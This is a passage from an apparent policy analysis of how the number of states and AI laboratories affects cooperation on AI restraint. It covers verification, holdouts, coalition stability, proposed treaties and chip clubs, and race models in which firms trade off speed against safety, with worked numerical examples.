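It is harder to see what the chips are doing. From outside, a data centre training a new model may look much like one serving customers. A better algorithm lets a laboratory get more out of the same chips without changing anything a satellite can see. A laboratory can also keep a finished model for internal use. Violations of a limit on algorithms or unreleased models would therefore take a long time to detect, whether the agreement had two parties or ten.

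*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. The Soviet government refused on-site inspections because it expected American inspectors to spy. Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. Arms talks in the 1950s were mostly for show, even though only two parties really mattered.

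The United States and the Soviet Union made progress on arms control where they could verify compliance without inspectors. They negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests, disagreeing mainly about inspections. In 1963 they settled for a more limited ban that covered tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect by itself. Reconnaissance satellites also let them count each other's missile launchers from the 1960s, and they relied on this in the arms agreements of 1972. By analogy, governments may find it easier to limit data centres than algorithms, even if algorithms matter more.

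Having few parties makes some breaches easier to trace. Suppose a chipmaker reports that it sold 100,000 chips to the members of an agreement. A member that bought 40,000 can work out that the others bought 60,000, but it can tell how many each bought only if there is just one other member. Inspectors can also spend more time on each site when there are fewer sites. But better information can be harmful, because in some race models firms take more risks when they can see how close their rivals are.

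The parties also have to agree on what counts as a breach. Oye notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of what would violate their détente agreement. One solution he cites is CoCom, the committee through which NATO members and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. It kept a list of banned goods, so nobody had to retaliate over the sale of goods that weren't on it. An AI agreement would need something similar, for example a rule on whether further training of an existing model counts as a new training run.

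### Relative gains between two actors and among many

The analysis so far assumes that each actor cares only about its own payoff. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) asked what happens when actors care more about outdoing each other. He found that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but matters less when there are more than two. It also matters much less when the actors weren't already in a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals should therefore find it easier to agree on common tests than on a slowdown.

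A simple example, which is not Snidal's own model, shows why the number of actors matters. Suppose two of *n* actors make a deal that gives each of them 1 and the others nothing, and each cares only about its position relative to its average rival. One of each partner's *n* − 1 rivals also gains 1, so the average rival gains 1/(*n* − 1) and the partner moves ahead by (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1). With only two actors, this relative gain is zero, so neither has a reason to sign.

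The result changes if the deal produces a public good. Suppose the two partners each give up 1 unit of payoff for restraint that benefits all *n* actors equally. The shared benefit doesn't change anyone's relative position, but each partner loses 1 unit relative to every actor outside the deal.

| Actors in total | Change in a partner's relative position: private deal worth 1 to each partner | Change in a partner's relative position: restraint that costs each partner 1 |
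|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| 10 | +0.89 | −0.89 |

A private deal, such as two laboratories sharing research only with each other, becomes more attractive as the number of rivals grows, because the partners gain an advantage over more competitors. Partial restraint, such as two laboratories slowing down while eight others carry on, becomes less attractive because more rivals benefit without restraining themselves. If all the actors exercise restraint together, their relative positions don't change, however many there are.

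Snidal's result may not apply to a slowdown. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, his model covers two cooperating states that face others outside the deal, and his conclusion fails for public goods when states care about both absolute and relative gains. The summary gives no proof, but the last column of the table supports the same conclusion.

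Two other critics questioned his assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, argued that states compare gains as percentages rather than amounts, and that new states now usually appear because an old one breaks up. Under these assumptions, concern about relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation as the number of states rises. Percentages matter because an equal split can favour the weaker state. If a state with 100 units of power and one with 10 each gain 5, the ratio between them falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

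In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the problem. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result didn't depend on those assumptions. Even by Snidal's account, though, relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are central, as the United States and China are in AI.

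### When the prize is lasting dominance

The political scientist Robert Powell argued that states' concern for relative gains results from their circumstances. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) summarises his view as being that how much a state cares about a rival's gains depends on how secure it is. A rival's extra income is a small worry if the rival can't turn it into a serious threat.

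Fearon argues that relative gains block a mutually beneficial deal only under two conditions. The side that gains more cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage to extract further concessions later, and the two sides cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the current balance between them. Fearon found little evidence of fears about relative gains in the trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Japan that other scholars had cited. Such fears are easier to justify if one actor might gain permanent dominance through AI, because nobody could hold it to its promises afterwards.

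Permanent dominance also removes the threat of retaliation. As the blog post points out, the prisoner's dilemma stops being the right model once one player can destroy the other. Fearon says much the same about civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state may leave its opponents too weak to respond.

In the cartel example, suppose a hidden breach gives the cheat a chance *q* of taking the whole market permanently, and leaves it with nothing if it fails. A firm that keeps to the agreement has a permanent share of 1/*n*. A firm therefore expects to gain by cheating whenever *q* is greater than 1/*n*, however patient it is, because both the whole market and the 1/*n* share would last forever. In a fair race between equals, each firm would win with probability 1/*n*. A secret head start raises the cheat's chance above that, so the agreement fails for any number of firms.

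The danger of the race could still deter firms from breaking the agreement. If a head start raises a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the race has more than a one-in-six chance of ending in a disaster that destroys the prize. The threshold is the same with ten firms if the head start raises the cheat's chance by the same proportion, from 10% to 12%. In this example, the incentive to cheat depends on how dangerous the actors think the race is and how much a head start helps, and the number of actors makes no difference.

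Leads at the AI frontier have been short so far, which suggests that rivals can usually still respond to a breach. But this may not reassure a government or laboratory that expects a decisive breakthrough.

### What one refusal is worth

A holdout is an actor that delays or refuses consent because the agreement is worth little without that actor. A smaller group needs fewer consents, but each one matters more. The table below uses the payoffs from the slowdown game to show how much the others lose if one laboratory refuses to join, and the chance that all of them agree if each independently has a 10% chance of refusing.

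| Laboratories | Share of the others' gain that one refusal destroys | Chance that everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 81% |
| 3 | 67% | 73% |
| 5 | 29% | 59% |
| 10 | 12% | 35% |

If there are only two laboratories, either can end the agreement by refusing, so each can demand a lot in return for signing. But in a group of ten, the other nine lose little by going ahead without a laboratory that demands too much. Laboratories with more leverage will probably refuse more often, so assuming a fixed 10% chance of refusal is too simple.

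In a larger group, members can threaten to go ahead without a holdout. Fearon cites the negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty to complete Europe's internal market, in which France and Germany suggested that they might make their own arrangement if Britain kept stalling. He adds that such threats have less effect on a state that is essential to any agreement. The United States and China could make this threat to a smaller AI power, but neither could easily make it to the other.

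This advantage of large groups disappears if one racing laboratory is enough to cause a disaster. Any single refusal then destroys the whole gain, and a group of ten has ten potential holdouts instead of two. Oye describes a similar limit on how small a group can be. A country can open its market to a single partner, but an embargo can fail if even one supplier breaks it. A strict limit on AI development is more like the embargo.

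A third party can also make a settlement impossible even if nobody is holding out. According to a standard theory of war, two well-informed states that can keep their promises always have some settlement that both prefer to fighting, because fighting harms both. Gallop (2016) found in *More Dangerous Than Dyads* that this may not be true of three states.

In an invented example, three states divide 9 units of territory, and any two could attack the third and end up with 8 between them after wartime losses. A pair would have no reason to attack only if it already held at least 8 units, and giving every pair that much would take at least 12 in total. With only two states, there is no third for a pair to attack, so this problem doesn't arise. This suggests that if a group of middle powers built its own frontier laboratory, as Abecassis and colleagues propose, the United States and China might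 find it harder to reach a stable deal.

### Why a longer future can delay a deal

Actors who care more about the future have more to lose from retaliation, so many theorists had assumed that they find it easier to cooperate. Fearon argued that caring about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but not necessarily easier to reach, because actors have more reason to hold out for better terms when the agreement will last for decades.

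In his model, two states prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each wants a different one. Each waits for the other to give in, and both are worse off the longer they wait. Once one concedes, they carry out the deal as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state can gain by cheating until the other finds out.

To put numbers on this, suppose a deal is worth 1 a year in total, and the states disagree about who gets 0.8 of it and who gets 0.2. Having no deal costs each state 1 a year. Cheating brings in 2 a year until the other state detects it, and then cooperation ends for good. Fearon's formulas give these results:

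| Value today of a payoff of 1 in a year's time | Average time before one state concedes | Longest detection lag at which the deal can still be enforced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.61 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 0.37 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.14 | 6 weeks | 3 months |

States that care most about the future can tolerate the longest detection lags, but they also take the longest to agree. Governments that expect AI to settle the balance of power within a year or two would be near the bottom of the table. They would have less reason to hold out but would need to catch cheating within a few months.

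The terms also affect enforcement. With an equal split, the deal in the third row could survive a lag of about eight months instead of six, because the state with the worse terms is the most tempted to cheat. States hold out for less time when having no deal harms them more. In Fearon's own example, that harm is five times the value of what the states are arguing over, and they discount the future by 10% a year. About 63% of disputes then end within a year, even in the slowest case. So if both governments become more afraid of an AI accident, they should settle sooner.

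States often don't know how much the other side loses by waiting. A government can say that a continued race suits it, but its rival has little reason to believe this unless the government keeps racing. When the model includes this uncertainty, the state that loses less from having no deal holds out longer and usually gets the deal it wants. An AI leader that thinks it is winning would have a reason to delay and a good chance of getting better terms.

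In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to wait for the Soviet Union to concede, even though the arms race was costly. Disputes over terms can also stop friendly states from agreeing, as in 1927, when Britain and the United States failed to settle what parity in cruisers meant.

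Deadlines can help if the parties believe in them. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired.

The model's main weakness is that it allows only two possible deals. Real negotiators can propose a compromise, and in models where both sides can make any offer and know each other's costs, they usually agree at once. Long delays can still occur when they don't know each other's costs, but Fearon says it is theoretically unclear whether a longer future lengthens these delays. Even in his two-deal model, one side may concede immediately.

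Repetition can also reward stubbornness if mutual racing is the worst outcome for everyone. Oye compares this situation to chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Drivers who expect to play again may refuse to swerve to build a reputation. Two laboratories that both fear a race could behave the same way, each continuing to race to convince the other that it will never slow down first.

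Oye suggests dividing a large deal into small steps, so that a party that cheats at one step loses the benefit of all later steps. A limit on AI training that came up for renewal every three months would do this, and should also reduce holding out, since each round of bargaining would have lower stakes. But if the parties expected the first agreement to become the starting point for every renewal, they would bargain over it as though it were permanent.

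### Where small numbers help

Having few parties helps most clearly with monitoring, because there are fewer places to inspect and it is easier to work out who cheated. This advantage covers only what rivals or inspectors can observe. Punishment is also easier to target and more credible between two parties than among ten, unless a breach could make the cheater permanently dominant.

Having few actors helps bargaining least. Two parties have less to coordinate and can't form coalitions against each other, but neither can go ahead without the other, so their negotiations may stall over terms even when both could detect cheating and would punish it.

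The absence of a deal doesn't show which of these problems prevented it. Fearon points out that states rarely negotiate seriously over agreements they think they couldn't enforce. Studies of negotiations therefore tend to find disputes over terms and little fear of cheating, because serious talks often never began in the cases where cheating was the main worry.

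## Small clubs of states: stability, exclusion and new entrants

In economists' simplest model of environmental treaties, only three states will join an agreement and stay in it when nobody can force them to, whether the world contains three states or two hundred. An agreement can therefore include every state in a small group but will leave out most of a large one. This is a good argument that having few actors eases cooperation, but it rests on assumptions that AI only partly meets.

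### Why the coalition stops at three

The model has two stages. Each state first decides whether to join the coalition. The members then choose the effort that is best for them jointly, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists had already used this model to study cartels. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) were among the first papers to apply it to treaties. Carraro and Siniscalco found that stable coalitions exist but only a small number of countries join them. Barrett concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource.

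Suppose that each unit of effort, such as a month's delay in training, benefits every state by 1, and that a state making *q* units loses *q*²/2, so each extra unit sets it back more than the last. A state acting alone makes one unit, because it would lose more from any further effort than it would gain. A coalition of *n* states counts the benefit to all its members, so each of them makes *n* units.

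If there are *N* states in all, each member gets *n*²/2 + *N* − *n*. When a member leaves, the others cut their effort to *n* − 1 and the one that left goes back to a single unit. It then gets (*n* − 1)² + *N* − *n* + ½. Staying is better than leaving by

(*n* − 1)(3 − *n*)/2

This is positive for a coalition of two, zero for three and negative for anything larger. *N* has dropped out. With ten states the payoffs are:

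| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

The third member is indifferent between joining and staying out, so the limit is three if we assume that indifferent states join and two if we do not. Karp and Sakamoto (2018) make this assumption in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*.

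Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, explain such limits by separating what a newcomer loses by joining from what it gains. The newcomer first has to match the effort of the existing members, which leaves it worse off by (*n* − 2)²/2, where *n* is the number of members including the newcomer. Everyone in the coalition then adds one more unit of effort, which is worth ½ to the newcomer however many members there are. The loss and the gain are equal for the third member, but for the fourth the loss is 2 and the gain is still ½.

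They also show that the limit holds beyond the case where costs rise with the square of effort. It applies whenever benefits simply add up and the cost of each further unit of effort rises at a steady or increasing rate, provided a state acting alone would make some effort. In a similar example from Karp and Sakamoto, the size of the coalition depends on the shape of the cost curve, not on the amount of harm at stake. If costs rise faster than the square of effort, only two states join. As the curve flattens towards a straight line, the coalition grows to include every state.

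A coalition of three is worth a lot or very little, depending on how many states matter:

| States that matter | Share of them that join | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 12% |
| 20 | 15% | 3% |

### When restraint is all or nothing

Karp and Simon also consider the case where a state must either stop or not stop, with nothing in between. The stable coalition is then the smallest group whose members gain by acting without the rest (the k-group described earlier), because any extra member can leave without the others abandoning restraint. In the slowdown game, that group has two states. It would have eight if a state lost 7.5 times as much from its own restraint as each state gained from it.

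Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proves mathematically that Olson was right about small groups, in the sense that a treaty with no outside enforcer can secure full cooperation only among a few countries. But he finds that, depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough.

Oddly, making restraint less burdensome can shrink the coalition. If the cost ratio fell from 7.5 to 3.75, the stable coalition would go from eight states to four. With ten states in all, the total gain would still rise from 20 to 25.

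### What AI changes

The model treats all states as equal, so it predicts how many will join but not which ones. In AI, which states join matters more than how many. A coalition of three states without the United States would achieve almost nothing, while the United States and China alone would cover most of the world's computing capacity.

The model also leaves out any advantage from being ahead: an outsider benefits from other states' restraint but doesn't overtake them. Suppose three states play the slowdown game, and an outsider's lead lowers each restrained state's payoff by 3. Two states that slow down together then get −1 each instead of 2, which is worse than having no deal, so a two-state agreement is no longer stable. If all three slow down, they still get 6 each. A state that leaves can expect the other two to speed up again, which would leave it with 0, so the three-state agreement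 is now stable.

This result holds only if the two remaining states notice the breach and catch up. As in the cartel example, a coalition of any size may fail if a secret head start is likely to decide the race permanently.

### How larger coalitions hold together

Real treaties often have more members than the model allows. Karp and Sakamoto cite a list of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements made between 1800 and 2018, including amendments and protocols. Some have many members, and most members comply even where the treaty sets no penalties.

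Karp and Sakamoto's own explanation is that states negotiate more than once without knowing who will end up inside. In the ten-state example, if talks collapse and a random three form the next coalition, each state has a 30% chance of being a member and a 70% chance of free riding, for an expected payoff of 14.3. A coalition of five gives each member 17.5, so none of them wants to reopen the talks. A member that leaves gets 21.5, but only for one round, because the remaining four get just 14 each and would rather start again. A patient state therefore stays. The threat of new talks is weaker if everyone expects them to produce another large coalition at once, which is why Karp and Sakamoto think success requires "sober optimism".

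Whether a state leaves a coalition depends largely on what it expects the others to do. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the small-coalition school with a more hopeful one, which draws on cooperative game theory and assumes that all cooperation ends if one state leaves. Under that assumption, a state leaving the full coalition of ten would get 9.5, not the 81.5 it would get if the other nine kept cooperating, so it would stay and get 50.

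Negotiators can write this threat into the treaty. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* models a clause under which a treaty takes effect only once enough states have signed, and finds that it can sustain a partial coalition. If six of the ten must sign, each of the six gets 22 with the treaty and 9.5 without it. But if one leaves, the other five would still gain by going ahead, so the threat works only if the leaver believes they won't.

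Members can also pay outsiders to join. If a fourth state joins a coalition of three, it loses 1.5 and the existing members gain 2.5 each, so they could cover its loss by paying 0.5 each. But each of them would then have 13.5 and could get 15.5 by leaving. This is why Carraro and Siniscalco found that transfers can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment.

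### The case for a club

Writers on diplomacy came to prefer small groups for more practical reasons. In 2009 the columnist Moisés Naím, a former Venezuelan trade minister, argued for "minilateralism", meaning bringing together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. The political scientist David Victor similarly argued that climate cooperation should start among the few countries that emit the most. The members of such a club agree among themselves instead of waiting for a universal treaty.

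VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that limiting the UN climate talks to the twenty or so largest emitters would help, but splitting the talks into smaller groups of countries would not. The benefit comes from leaving out states that hardly affect the result.

Robert Falkner, another political scientist, distinguished the claim that fewer parties bargain more easily from the claim that a club can reserve benefits for its members. He doubted that reducing the number of parties would achieve much alone, because the largest emitters disagree with one another. Reserving benefits for members addresses free riding directly, because outsiders don't receive those benefits.

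The economist William Nordhaus developed that idea in 2015. Members of his climate club would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, he found no stable coalition that cut emissions by more than a minimal amount. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in most regions, but higher prices needed higher tariffs. Karp and Sakamoto point out that his pessimism about clubs without sanctions comes from one of the simplest models.

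Larger clubs need harsher penalties to keep members from leaving. In a five-state club, a member gains 4 by leaving, so each of the other four must be able to impose a loss of 1. In the ten-state example, the gain is 31.5, so each of the other nine must be able to impose a loss of 3.5.

Clubs also have drawbacks. Outsiders may respond to members' restraint by doing more of what members have given up, an effect known as leakage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that leakage further strengthens the incentive to free ride. In AI, customers, investors and researchers could move to a country outside the club.

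States that had no part in writing the rules may also see no reason to obey them or to share what they know about a hidden data centre. A club can also shield its members from outside pressure to do more. At the UN climate talks, small island states that emit almost nothing press the large emitters for deeper cuts, but a club of large emitters would exclude them. A club of AI powers would likewise leave out the countries that share the risk of an accident but have no prospect of winning the race.

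### A club led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty on these lines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. (Their David Abecassis is not the Adrien Abecassis of the multinational blueprint.)

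The proposed limits on training are set in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in any member state would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

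Any state could join the treaty, but the United States and China would govern it as the only initial members of its Executive Council. The council would act by consensus and could amend the treaty without the consent of the other member states. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agreement responds faster when few parties have to approve a change, and they expect other powerful states to negotiate for seats.

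Their treatment of non-signatories is much harsher than Nordhaus's tariff:

- Members would refuse, by default, to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them.
- Members could spy on them for signs of dangerous AI work, and would be encouraged to help one another do so.
- Members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort sabotage or bomb the hardware of a state that was trying to build superintelligence.

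A state would gain little by leaving. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

These terms remove most of the reward for free riding, so the limit of three need not apply. Scher and colleagues think the penalties are necessary because a pause by fewer countries would not last. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The second figure may already be too high, since PYMNTS has described a model from France's Mistral as matching the frontier.

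France also shows the limits of the penalties. It has nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb its data centres is hardly believable. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council will join only if it suits them, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The penalties are weakest against the two states that matter most. The Executive Council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection of a suspected site or to find that a member has broken the treaty, so either government could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding against it. That leaves each side's own intelligence service and its freedom to act alone, which is roughly what deters them now. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each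 government permanently shut down the other's chips. They also acknowledge that neither government is ready for such a treaty; the two have so far agreed only to a dialogue.

### Access to chips as the benefit of membership

Belfield would instead build a club starting with the allies that control the chip supply. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard, and an international agency would check that they do. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards.

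Safety benefits everyone, including states that contribute nothing, but access to chips can be withheld. Belfield proposes making that access conditional on safety regulation, which would give states a reason to regulate even if they would rather leave the work to others. Supplier states would have their own reason to enforce the rule, because a "compute haven" with lax regulation would undercut their firms as a tax haven undercuts their revenue. The restriction would also be narrow, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated that it would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips.

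Only five supplier states would have to take part, and they are allies. But a club that is easy to form because its members agree may leave out the actor whose restraint it needs, and China would start outside this one. Belfield argues that China would still be better off than under the present export controls, because it would have a way to regain access to chips. That offer is worth less as Chinese chips catch up, and it loses its value once China can make good enough ones itself. In 2024 he thought a fully domestic supply chain was years or even decades away, but export controls give China a strong reason to build one sooner.

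He expects resentment elsewhere too. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object that it divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not, and a chip club would face the same objection. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that could resent the conditions.

Belfield's club can therefore discipline states that need to buy chips, but not a rival that is learning to do without them. MIRI's pact between the two rivals covers the actors that matter most, but has no dependable way to punish either. Combining the two approaches would make sense in principle, with Washington offering chips in exchange for verified Chinese restraint. But the United States would have to give up an advantage before it could be sure of what it was getting in return.

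### Mid-sized states as a third actor

Both plans assume that other states will settle for being customers. Abecassis and colleagues argue that they shouldn't, and want what they call bridge powers to build a frontier model together. In their view, a country that relies on American or Chinese models risks having its access cut or its data copied, while one that avoids them risks falling behind economically and militarily.

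Countries other than the United States and China have considerable AI resources. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If the chips were equivalent to H100s, they would total nearly half the American stock of October 2025, though that stock will have grown a great deal by then. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

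In the simplest coalition model, two or three states can form a stable coalition that includes everyone, and free riding begins with the fourth. It therefore matters a great deal whether the bridge powers act together. If France, Canada, Japan and South Korea each backed a national champion, the group would grow from two to six, whereas acting as a bloc would bring it only to three. The earlier warnings still apply, since each additional party can hold out and a third actor allows two to gang up on one.

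Abecassis and colleagues also describe frontier models as valuable cards in future negotiations over AI, which suggests that a bloc might enter the race partly to gain a say in how it ends. A club that gives seats to states with leverage over AI, as MIRI's would, gives other states a reason to acquire it. The incumbents could avoid this by offering seats early, before other states spend billions to earn them, or by giving mid-sized states influence on some other basis, such as their control of chipmaking equipment.

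### Whether the group will stay small

The cost of being at the frontier is rising, but the cost of reaching any given level of capability is falling. Abecassis and colleagues project the price of the leading training run to 2028. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. Combining the two, and ignoring any fall in the price of computation, gives:

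| Year | Leading training run | Run that matches the leader of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $370 million |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $120 million |

By 2030 the cost in the last column would be about $14 million. While the race continues, competitors have to meet the rising costs in the middle column, so the group may well stay small or shrink. A restraint agreement stops those costs from rising by holding the leaders at a fixed level, but the cost of reaching that level still falls by two-thirds every year. A club that succeeds in slowing its members therefore makes entry easier for everyone else.

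Open-weight models shorten the time new entrants need to catch up. These models trail the leaders by months, so soon after a freeze anyone with enough hardware could have a model close to the limit and try to improve it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had used more computation than their proposed treaty would allow. Since nobody can recall models whose weights are already public, they would ban large-scale further training of them instead. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to open-weight releases as models become more dangerous. Ending these releases would keep the group smaller for a time, but it would also strengthen the case for mid-sized states to build their own models.

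A new laboratory could gain much of the knowledge it needs by hiring a few dozen people from the top AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies have about 5,000 research staff, and quote a research head at Amazon who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit research into algorithms, because better algorithms would erode their limits on computation. They recognise that restricting research is controversial, but argue that a treaty limiting only computation would last just a few years. The average rate of progress is an uncertain guide because a single advance can be large. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of ordinary progress. The small number of states helps much less with a ban on research, which would have to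 hold across thousands of individuals, some of whom could work on ordinary computers in a country outside the club.

Incumbents can respond to a likely entrant by cutting off its supplies, admitting it or offering it benefits to stay out. Cutting off chips works as long as frontier models need chips that only a few companies can make, but it encourages the entrant to find alternatives. Admitting the entrant brings its programme under inspection but adds another veto. The benefits for staying out could include access to the incumbents' models and data centres, which Scher and colleagues suggest as an inducement to join. However, the bridge powers' main complaint is that the United States or China could withdraw such access at will. To address this, the incumbents would have to make their offer hard to withdraw, for instance by placing the data centres on the bridge powers' own territory. Those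 data centres would also give the bridge powers the hardware to start training if the agreement collapsed.

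## Models of the AI race that vary the number of rivals

In a race model, rivals with no agreement between them compete to reach an AI milestone first, and each chooses between speed and safety. In most of the models that vary the number of rivals, adding rivals makes the race more dangerous, but in one the race is most dangerous with two. The results differ mainly because the models use different assumptions about how much of the danger a rival creates by rushing falls on that rival.

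### Skill, safety and information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later ones cite. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a certain level of skill and can go faster by skimping on safety.

A simple version of the model can be solved exactly. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety level, wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds its AI safely. Such a loss is worth 0.75 at an enmity of one quarter and 0, the same as a disaster, at full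 enmity.

The table gives the risk of disaster in two settings. In the first, hostile teams have full enmity and a maximum skill of 1, so skill counts for no more than safety. In the second, mild teams have an enmity of one quarter and a maximum skill of 4.

| What each team knows about skill | 2 hostile teams | 5 hostile teams | 2 mild teams | 5 mild teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
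| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 6% | 14% |

When teams know nothing about any team's skill, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds danger only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more rivals. Hostile teams therefore take less care as their number grows.

When every team's skill is public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. If it takes more, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety. With more teams, the top two are usually closer in skill, so the leader takes more risk.

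More teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own skill and enmity is mild. A team that knows it is very skilled expects to win even if it takes full precautions. With mild enmity, the chance that no team is skilled enough to take full precautions falls from about one in ten with two teams to one in 32 with five, even though each of the five needs more skill before it feels safe taking them.

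*Racing to the precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also finds that teams take more risks when they know more about each other, which is a problem for the view that laboratories should be more open.

### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among more or fewer firms, whereas in the simple version above each new team brings its own skill to the race. The firms are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A firm can't use the same resources for both speed and safety. As the industry splits into more firms, a larger share of the pool goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

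An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Each firm has an equal part of the pool, and its chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 3. The winner causes a disaster with a probability of 20% if it put a quarter of its resources into speed, and 40% if it put in everything. (The probability is 0.4 times the square root of the fraction spent on speed.)

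| Firms | Part of the pool spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff from winning | Expected payoff when a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 39% | 25% | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 46% | 27% | −0.09 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 51% | 29% | −0.14 | −0.86 |

With four or more firms, winning has a negative expected value because the risk of disaster outweighs the prize. Each firm still races because it would do even worse if a rival won. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a similar threshold number of firms in their own model. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but they still race when there are more, even though they then expect a loss from reaching it.

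UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, published a plain-language account of the paper. In it, Dziuda explains that a firm that stayed out of the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms might therefore have selfish reasons to want rules that bind the whole industry. This would explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and call for regulation while investing billions in it.

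Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can spend more on both safety and capability. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk when there are few firms, even if it would reduce risk when there are many.

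### When two rivals are the worst number

Mattias Polborn, the third of these economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

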